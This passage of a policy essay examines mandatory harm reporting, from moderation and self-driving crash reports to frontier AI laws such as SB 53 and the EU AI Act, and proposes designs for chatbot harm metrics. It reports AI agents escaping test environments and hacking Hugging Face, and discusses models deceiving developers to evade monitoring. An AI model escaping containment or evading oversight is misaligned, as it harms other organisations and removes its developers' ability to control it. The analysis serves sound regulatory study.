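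The templates also cover how well automated moderation works. One measure is recall, the share of rule-breaking content that a system catches. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for ads. It probably calculated the two figures in different ways, since taken literally they would mean that its system missed 99.85 percent of rule-breaking videos and comments but almost no bad ads. If so, the template standardised the measure's name but not how it is calculated.

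This is still better than NetzDG, because outsiders can now find contradictions by comparing two large records with a computer. But both records come from the platform, so they can't reveal moderation decisions that it left out of both. They also count the platform's actions against bad content but not how much of it people saw. Meta's internal surveys came closer to measuring harm.

The DSA also makes very large platforms pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor finds problems, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. This gives auditors more influence than they have under New York's law, but the platform still makes the final decision unless the Commission intervenes.

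The clearest example of changed conduct is TikTok's decision to stop rewarding people in the EU for watching videos. In April 2024 it launched an app in France and Spain that offered these rewards, without first giving the Commission the risk assessment that the DSA requires for such a feature. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. It probably did this more because of the threat of suspension than because of anything a risk assessment would have contained.

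### Why disengagements misled

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a human driver on board to report "disengagements", the times when the driver took over because the technology failed or safety required it. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

In 2019 Waymo, Google's sister company, drove about 1.45 million miles and reported 110 disengagements, or one every 13,219 miles. The Chinese company Baidu drove 108,300 miles and reported six, or one every 18,050 miles. Baidu's technology ranked first in California on this measure, but three more disengagements would have put it behind Waymo.

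Companies' influence over their own scores was a bigger problem than the small numbers. A company could raise its score by testing on empty suburban roads instead of in central San Francisco. It also had to judge which takeovers by the test driver were necessary for safety. Google had replayed some of them in a simulator to see what the car would have done. This is a sensible way to learn from takeovers, but it gives the company a lot of control over the total.

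The worst flaw of the disengagement count was that it rewarded the wrong behaviour by treating a safety measure as a failure. A cautious company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which produces more disengagements and fewer crashes. A driver who knows that the company wants a low count may wait a second longer before taking over, so the metric could increase harm.

### Crash reports

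Crashes are a better measure, since other people usually notice them. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The order covers crashes where the technology was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched itself off just before it. For driver assistance, companies must report crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or injure a pedestrian or cyclist, among others, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

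The crash totals are hard to use as a safety ranking. The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Cars that automatically send data to their maker also produce more reports than equally dangerous cars that don't, a problem that hospital reporting shares. NHTSA notes on its crash-data page that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as full self-driving, and vice versa.

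An amendment in June 2025 loosened the order. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes (Mondaq, *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*). Self-driving companies also no longer have to report minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage (Automotive Service Association, *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). Leaving out minor crashes makes sense if they obscure the important ones. But anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 would need to remove them from the earlier figures too, or the rule change will look like an improvement in safety.

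### From one report to a recall

Individual crash reports have been more useful than the totals. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after 22 reports of crashes or possible traffic violations, some of which Waymo had filed under the order. Several crashes involved gates and chains that a competent driver would have seen. Waymo fixed the software that November and formally recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025. Waymo might have found the fault without the order, since it watches its cars closely, but investigators would have had far less evidence.

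Cruise, then owned by General Motors, filed misleading reports with NHTSA about a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the person about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behave after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The penalties were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions, so losing its permits and public trust must have mattered far more.

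Cruise was caught because there was a video and California's regulators were also asking questions. A company that leaves something out of a report about a private chatbot conversation is much less likely to be caught.

### An audit that no law required

An older case, about software that guesses whether a face is male or female, had better results than most of these rules. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of African and European politicians. All three made many more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The researchers privately sent the companies the results in December 2017, then published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

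Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study hadn't covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates between the groups each product handled worst and best, in percentage points:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
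| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they did. Amazon and Kairos still had gaps about as large as those the named companies had in 2017.

Publicity probably sped up the named companies' improvements, since they cited it and moved quickly, but the study can't show by how much. The table can't be read as a difference-in-differences result because the comparison companies have no figure for 2017. Their gaps might have been 60 points then, in which case they improved too.

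The companies might also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. They didn't have the original set, but they could have built a similar one using the method published in the first study. A 2019 US government test of 189 face recognition algorithms found that many still wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. That was a different task, and nobody had embarrassed the companies about it in the same way.

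IBM's own retest shows why outside testing mattered. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for women with darker skin, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99 percent confidence.

The fix was also unusually attractive to the companies because training on more varied faces reduced overall errors by 6 to 8 percentage points, which made the product better to sell as well as fairer. With Meta's scam ads, by contrast, less harm meant less revenue. But IBM later built a more varied training set from Flickr photographs of people who hadn't agreed to this use.

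### Who counts, who checks and what happens next

| | Who defined the number | Who could check it | What followed from a bad number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audits | The city set the formula, but employers decided whether it applied | An auditor the employer paid, then a city agency that missed most problems | Nothing under this law |
| German complaint counts | Each platform, through its form | The Federal Office of Justice | A fine for undercounting, but none for a high count |
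| EU moderation reports | The Commission, though platforms interpreted its terms differently | Paid auditors, and researchers with the database | Possible investigation |
| California disengagements | The state, but companies judged which takeovers counted | Hardly anyone, since only the company saw most of them | Bad press |
| US crash reports | NHTSA | NHTSA, often with police reports or video | Investigation, and sometimes a recall |
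| Face-analysis audit | Outside researchers | Anyone who built a similar set of photographs | Bad press, alongside named rivals |

The evidence that products changed is strongest for the crash order and the face audit. In both cases the company didn't control the number, but the two have little else in common. NHTSA can force a recall, while Buolamwini and Gebru had no legal power. Their audit relied on a cheap fix and on three rivals seeing each other's results, as US factories saw each other's emissions. Where a fix is expensive, the threat of a recall or a lost permit is probably more dependable.

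The crash order also worked without a reliable total of crashes. Nobody could calculate Waymo's crash rate from its reports, but a cluster of cars driving into gates was enough to start an investigation. For rare, serious harms, a detailed account of each case may be more useful to a regulator than a yearly count.

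## Reporting rules for frontier AI models and companion chatbots

The first laws on frontier AI mostly require documents and incident reports. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages from the same date. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Only California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, requires companies to regularly report a count related to harm to people.

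| | Regular number | Documents | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None from companies | Safety framework, report on each new model, quarterly summary of risks from internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | None from companies | The same | To an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | None from companies | The same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | To the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours |
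| EU AI Act and code of practice | Energy use, if the EU's AI Office requests it | Safety framework and a report on each model | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 243 | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Protocols for handling suicidal thoughts | None |

### What the three states require

The state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put extra duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The laws are so similar that GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as apparently "intentionally coordinated".

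Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It also sends the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models, usually every three months. The state collects these summaries and the incident reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

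None of these documents has to contain a particular figure. Each developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, so readers may not be able to compare two companies' results. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep specific tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out a count of harm, since a count of injuries stays meaningful when the technology changes.

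State totals will be the closest thing to a count of incidents. Every year from January 2027, California must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same from January 2028. The individual reports are exempt from public records law. Because the totals are anonymised, they also can't be used to compare companies, and comparison with rivals seems to have pushed US factories to cut their emissions.

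The laws turn a company's promises into duties. Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its own safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, where before it risked mainly embarrassment. But it can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law required companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The group had accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that requirement when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

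Illinois requires the most. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor, give it unredacted documents and publish at least a redacted version of its report. They can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The law also requires an anonymous channel for staff concerns and a quarterly summary for officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That summary may be more useful than the public reports because its readers can hold back a release.

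California also protects some employees who report dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The narrowing matters more in AI than it would in mining, where inspectors visit and can see violations themselves.

### Europe's deadlines

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other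 serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The code therefore covers many events that the American laws leave out. A single death can qualify, as can a cyberattack that hurts nobody.

The Act also requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but they need only give the figure to the AI Office on request. The environmental damage depends partly on this figure and partly on how the electricity was generated.

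The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can examine models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a violation.

### A count without a denominator

California's SB 243 requires each operator of a companion chatbot to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The operator must give the number of times it referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office must post the numbers online.

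The law bars operators from including anything else in the report, such as the number of users. If one operator reports 40,000 referrals and another reports 4,000, the first might have ten times as many users. Readers couldn't calculate even a referral rate from these reports, just as they can't calculate a crash rate from the reports on self-driving cars.

The first reports will cover 2026, when the law is already in force, so they can't provide a baseline from before the law. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in crisis can't serve as one either, because they count users who show signs of distress, not referrals.

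SB 243's other provisions may matter more than its yearly count. An operator can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from encouraging suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If chatbots become safer under this law, it will be hard to attribute the improvement to the yearly count.

### The incident that didn't count

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At a state hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

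SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", as its text in AGORA shows:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

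The first and third kinds require a physical injury, so they are a poor fit for a computer break-in. The second seems closer, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. But the risk must also be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A smaller cyberattack doesn't meet this threshold, no matter how far the model got out of control.

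Only the fourth kind can cover a near miss. A regulator might have argued that it applied here, but would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that the event revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, and it has little reason to conclude that one does.

Other safety laws require companies to report much smaller events. US mining companies have to report imminent-danger orders even if no one is hurt. Regulators of rare catastrophes need reports of near misses even more, because they may have nothing else to learn from before a catastrophe happens. California's first yearly total could easily be zero, which would reveal very little about the models' safety.

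The New York and Illinois rules wouldn't have covered the event either, because they use California's definition and differ only in having a shorter deadline. The text published by the New York State Senate also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have kept his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That bill counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The break-in would have been more likely to qualify under that definition, though a lawyer could still have disputed whether it increased the risk.

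A lower threshold wouldn't have fixed late discovery. SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and according to KQED, Hugging Face had detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A developer that monitors its tests poorly will discover fewer incidents and report them later. New York's rule is stricter but still depends on what the developer notices, because its 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened.

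OpenAI and a group of outside investigators told the public about the break-in. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, but Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep the break-in secret for long. An escape that damages only the developer's own systems would be much easier to hide.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. It says California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports this, because the reporting system missed it even though it was the kind of evidence the law should collect.

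### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) sent the state a letter comparing AI rules to regulations that could have held back the aerospace industry during the Space Race. A year later, the company became the first major AI lab to ask the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

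OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The public report on a model is now due only when the company releases it. Before that, the state may learn about the model's risks through the confidential summaries on internal use, but those cover the company's own assessments, which can't include dangers it hasn't thought of.

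The proposal defines serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had already disclosed, without requiring a death or a billion-dollar loss. However, it would not cover a model that disabled monitoring inside its own developer, unless another part of the law applied, so the definition may be a poor fit for future incidents.

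The request is still a notable change of position, but it doesn't show that reporting under SB 53 changed OpenAI's views. The company made the request after an embarrassing failure, and a stronger law would also apply to its competitors.

### Why METR wasn't reassured by Anthropic's report

Anthropic's risk report is the kind of document these laws encourage, and outsiders have examined it unusually closely. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

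METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This kind of safety is temporary, since a more capable model with the same safeguards could be dangerous.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. The company's tests give a reassuring result 95 percent of the time if the risk is low, but also 70 percent of the time if it is high. After a reassuring result, the chance that the risk is high is

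(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8%

The company has learned almost nothing from the tests. If they gave false reassurance only 5 percent of the time, the chance would fall below 1 percent. A company can therefore describe every test honestly in its risk report and reach the right conclusion without providing much evidence for it.

Anthropic let METR see examples that it had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, if they describe what they removed and why. METR's finding shows that readers of a redacted version can miss information that would change their assessment.

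The Illinois audit will give more outsiders this kind of access, but it may not answer METR's question. The auditor has to decide whether the company substantially complied with the law and its own framework. A company could pass by running every test it promised, even if the tests couldn't detect a dangerous model. This is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

METR's review did not come from mandatory auditing either. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and Latham & Watkins points out that this is a self-described commitment.

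### A threshold in a share prospectus

METR followed this in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

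Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the result. Publishing this metric, which is meant to warn the public about fast progress, may also show rivals how to achieve it.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a US company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. In the amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up, and Anthropic said it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

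This disclosure is far more specific than the general AI warnings in most securities filings, because the company told investors that it had passed a danger threshold it had set for itself. That threshold can be passed before any harm occurs, whereas most of SB 53's definition of an incident requires harm.

The timing suggests that METR's criticism may have contributed, but there are other explanations. Anthropic's lawyers had a strong reason to include the statement anyway, since investors can sue a company that misleads them, and Anthropic's own forecasts may have changed. So far the effect is only on reporting. It would extend to the company's conduct if the company added a safeguard or held back a model because it had met the threshold. SB 53 gives outsiders some leverage because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but only the state can enforce this requirement.

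### Is a test that escapes still research?

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a 4 December Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

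The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

Without such an exemption, a university lab might need a compliance department before it could run an experiment. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model reached another company's servers. The Commission can also cite its 2025 guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, not its release. The lawyers' argument is strongest if the company has never sold the model, and weaker if a version was already on the market.

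If the lawyers are right, Europe will have the same gap as California. Developers would have to report some harms from released models, but not damage caused during testing by their most capable models, which they haven't yet released.

Even if the investigations lead to safer testing, they won't be good evidence that reporting works by itself, because the companies disclosed the incidents publicly and the Commission can impose large fines. As with the recalls of self-driving cars, a report may be useful mainly because a powerful regulator can use it to start an investigation.

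### Looking for a release that changed

There is no documented case of a frontier developer delaying a release, altering a model or funding a safeguard because one of these laws required it to report something. The changes that companies have made mostly have other explanations:

| Change | More likely cause than a reporting duty |
|---|---|
| OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025 | A lawsuit the month before over the death of a 16-year-old user |
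| Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 | Lawsuits, press reports and questions from regulators |
| OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in |

The first two changes came before SB 243 took effect. Character.AI announced its decision about two weeks after Newsom signed the law, so it may have been preparing for the new rules on minors. But the reporting duty would not start for more than a year and a half, and the lawsuits were a far more immediate threat.

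Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its rules because of the incident. SB 53 may still lead OpenAI to explain the changes publicly, since it requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks.

Publishing a safety framework isn't good evidence that the law had an effect either, because the major developers were already doing this voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus, in the US and abroad, on requiring such frameworks. A law that requires what companies already do can stop them from quietly abandoning it. But to detect that benefit, a researcher would have to know which companies would have dropped their frameworks without the law.

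The laws may have had an effect even though no cases are public. A manager who knows the test results will appear in a report might ask for another week of work, and no outsider would hear about it. The US mine rule's effect was visible in injury records, but frontier AI has no equivalent records.

### How the thresholds could help

Nobody can yet estimate the causal effect of these laws, because there is no comparison group, outcome data or baseline. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, it covers nearly every American company at the frontier, and its incident reports are secret. In the same year, several labs disclosed escapes by their models, so a company that became more careful may have been reacting to those rather than to the law.

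Comparing states with and without AI laws won't help much in measuring the laws' effects, because developers release the same models across the country. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the state laws a de facto national standard.

The laws' size limits are more promising for testing whether the rules change behaviour. Economists often compare companies just above a legal cutoff with companies just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If a small difference in size wouldn't normally change behaviour much, a sudden change in behaviour at the cutoff is probably due to the rule.

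California requires frontier developers to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about new models. In 2027, a developer that had $520 million in revenue in 2026 must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, while one that had $480 million need not. If developers just above the revenue threshold spent clearly more time on safety testing than those just below it, the extra duties would be the likely reason. This comparison could not measure the effect of incident reporting, because both groups must do it.

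It would be hard to find enough companies to study. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers have revenue near the $500 million threshold, and the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which puts any lab owned by a technology giant far above it. Even the 24 companies in the UK carbon study were too few for a stable estimate. With three developers on each side of the threshold, one chief executive's decision could change the result.

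Researchers could get more cases by studying models instead of companies. A developer might train one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and another with 0.8 × 10²⁶. SB 53 requires a public report only on the first. The same staff work on both, so differences between companies would not affect the comparison. But developers may test both models under one policy, which would hide the law's effect, or move testers from the smaller model to the larger one, which would exaggerate it. Larger models may also need more testing for technical reasons.

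Researchers could also use Europe's lower cutoff to compare models. Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations normally fall under the strictest EU duties but not the state laws, while larger models fall under both. If testing increased more for the larger models when SB 53 took effect, the law might have contributed, but researchers would have to rule out the models' growing abilities as the cause.

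Researchers could also check whether an unusual number of models fall just below the cutoff of 10²⁶ operations. If so, developers are probably limiting their training to avoid the rules. The rules would then have changed what developers do, though perhaps not in the way lawmakers wanted. Models could not easily end up below the cutoff by accident or through creative accounting, because the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Researchers would need accurate figures for training compute, which many developers don't publish.

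Lawmakers may create a better experiment if they change the cutoffs that determine which companies the rules cover. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If the legislature extended the rules to more companies, researchers could compare those companies with ones still not covered, before and after the change.

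Researchers would have to start measuring before the change happened. They could record how long each developer tests a model, how often it delays a release after a bad result, and how the model does on a fixed set of outside tests. The start date of the Illinois audit, 2028, is more certain. Researchers therefore have all of 2027 to record what large developers do without the audit, and they could use the frontier developers below the $500 million threshold as a small comparison group.

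## How to design a harm metric that leads to decisions

The rules on mines, emissions and hiring software differed mainly in what companies had to count, who checked the figure and who could act on it. Legislators can decide all of this when they write an AI harm metric, and a company can decide most of it without waiting for a law.

In *Under what conditions is mandatory disclosure most likely to cause organisational change?* (2019), Leong and Hazelton name five conditions. The table applies them to a count of chatbot users in crisis who got a bad answer:

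| Condition | For the chatbot count |
|---|---|
| The indicator suits the people meant to use it | A school or regulator can read it without knowing how the company's software works |
| It has the right level of detail | Each product has its own figure, alongside a company total |
| Readers can compare it with a benchmark or with other companies | Every company uses the same definition |
| It links to other relevant information | The figure names the model version, so readers can match it to incident reports |
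| It has enough popular and political support | Someone will defend the rule when companies lobby against it |

According to de Villiers and colleagues, this list comes from the success of public pollution registers in America and a failure in health coverage. Two cases can't show that all five conditions are necessary, but the conditions make a decent checklist.

Leong and Hazelton also think a database often works better than company reports, because many readers care about an issue rather than a company. The evidence is mixed. US factories cut emissions after the EPA published comparable figures in a database. But mine safety records had been in a database for a decade, and mines improved only when companies had to copy the records into their reports to investors. An AI rule could require both a database and company reports at low cost.

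The five conditions are about getting information to outsiders. They don't cover whether the figure is right or what managers must do about it. De Villiers and colleagues use the conditions to explain why the EU's 2014 directive was weak. They blame missing metrics, but also weak assurance and small penalties, which aren't among the five.

### A fixed definition and a denominator

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and its detector flags 150,000 of them as possibly in crisis. Clinicians grade one conversation from each of 2,000 randomly chosen flagged users and find that the chatbot failed 120 of them, or 6 percent. Across all flagged users, that makes about 9,000 failures a week. Because the clinicians saw only a sample, the failure rate has a 95 percent range of

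0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000) ≈ 0.06 ± 0.0104

or roughly 7,400 to 10,600 failures. The company should publish the range too. If next week's estimate is 8,400, it has no grounds for announcing an improvement.

It should also publish two rates: 6 percent of flagged users and 90 per million users. US crash reports and California's chatbot law both leave out the denominator, so readers can't tell whether a high count means the product is dangerous or just popular.

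The law, not the company, should define what counts as a failure. When German platforms designed their own complaint forms, the number of complaints depended mostly on how the forms were designed. For the chatbot, a short checklist could cover whether the answer encouraged self-harm, gave information that would help with it, or never suggested a source of help.

Even then, graders will disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of the responses they graded. The range above accounts only for sampling error. If a stricter panel failed 8 percent of the same conversations, the count would rise to 12,000. Two clinicians should therefore grade each case, and each new panel should regrade some old cases to reveal any change in strictness.

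A mandate should also require companies to report the failure rate in live use and should name the baseline for comparisons. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65 percent in live use, but it gave no live failure rate, so nobody can calculate how many users got a bad response. Its test scores don't provide that rate either, because OpenAI chose unusually hard cases. It also used different baselines. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous version of GPT-5.

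### The users the detector misses

Suppose engineers then make the detector stricter, so that it flags only 75,000 users. If the chatbot still fails 6 percent of them, the company reports 4,500 failures instead of 9,000, even though the chatbot's answers haven't changed.

OpenAI explains that a detector for rare events has to trade precision against recall, so a company could honestly describe a stricter detector as more precise.

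Clinicians therefore have to grade unflagged conversations as well. Keeping the old detector running as a second, looser screen works better than picking these conversations at random, because the 4,500 missing failures are spread over almost 100 million users and a random sample of 2,000 would most likely contain none. Clinicians then grade 2,000 of the 75,000 users whom only the old detector flags, find a failure rate of about 6 percent, and add the missing 4,500 back to the count. The rule should prevent the company from tightening both screens at once.

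Some users in crisis will get past both screens. If clinicians grade 2,000 users whom neither screen flags and find no failures, the true failure rate in this group could still be as high as about 0.15 percent, or about 150,000 of nearly 100 million users. The company should report the number of failures in this group as unknown, not zero, and use complaints from users and families to look for patterns its screens miss.

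### Harm that moves

The count should include every product the company runs, including test versions and editions for schools, because US power companies let uncovered plants get dirtier while covered ones improved. A company total also works better than a separate count for each model. OpenAI now moves sensitive conversations that start with other models to safer ones, which probably helps users, but separate counts would make the older models seem to have improved when nobody had changed them.

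The company also needs a paired measure, a second number that gets worse if the company reduces failures in a harmful way. The easiest way to reduce failures is to make the chatbot end any conversation that mentions sadness and show a hotline number, but that would also cut off people who only wanted to talk about a bad day. Clinicians could grade a sample of these ordinary conversations too, and count how many the chatbot ended needlessly. If a million users a week have such a conversation and the share needlessly cut off rises from 2 to 6 percent, that's 40,000 more people a week. Managers might still accept this to prevent much graver failures, but they would have to do so knowing how many people it affects.

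A paired measure won't cover every other harm. The company should also publish how many staff work on unmeasured harms, because the easiest way to find more engineers for a measured harm is to move them from those teams.

### Check the conversations that passed

The UK carbon estimate is credible largely because outsiders verified the emissions. New York's bias audits also had auditors, but some of the audits used pooled or randomly generated data. For the chatbot, the auditor should draw the 2,000 cases rather than accept the company's selection.

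The auditor should also spend most of its time on answers that the company's clinicians passed, because reviewing only the failures could lower the count but not raise it. In the example, the passed answers represent 141,000 users. If the auditor regrades a sample and finds that 3 percent should have failed, the count rises by about 4,200.

### Somebody who can act

A cluster of crash reports led to a Waymo recall because the US road safety regulator could investigate and demand one. The chatbot harm figure should also go to a regulator that can make the company fix or withdraw a model. Inside the company, engineers should get a weekly figure for their own product, with examples of what went wrong, because doctors improved more when feedback covered their own work and came with specific advice.

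Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft template from July, rates incident reports as a main source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but of limited use to investors. A school district that buys a chatbot could write a maximum failure rate into the contract, which may well change the company's behavior sooner than a paragraph in its annual report would.

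The rest of the template has four parts: governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets. It includes good questions, such as who has ultimate authority over AI, how AI outcomes affect executives' evaluations, and which thresholds trigger action by the board. None of the main sustainability reporting standards has a topic on AI, so the template could help companies.

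But the template sets no required indicators. Partnership on AI tells companies to leave out anything that isn't material and to decide for themselves which metrics to publish, on the grounds that many AI harms don't suit numbers. That's true of some harms, but for common ones, leaving the choice to companies repeats the main weakness of the EU's 2014 directive. A company could follow the whole template without publishing a figure that can be compared with another company's. The template would work better if companies also had to publish a count, defined the same way for all of them, alongside their answers to its questions.

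### A rule for releasing the next model

An AI harm metric needs a decision rule, which is a commitment made in advance to take a stated action if the metric reaches a stated value. New York's bias audits have no such rule.

Suppose the company's next model fails 5 percent of 2,000 cases, compared with 6 percent for the current one. The improvement is

0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01 ± 0.014

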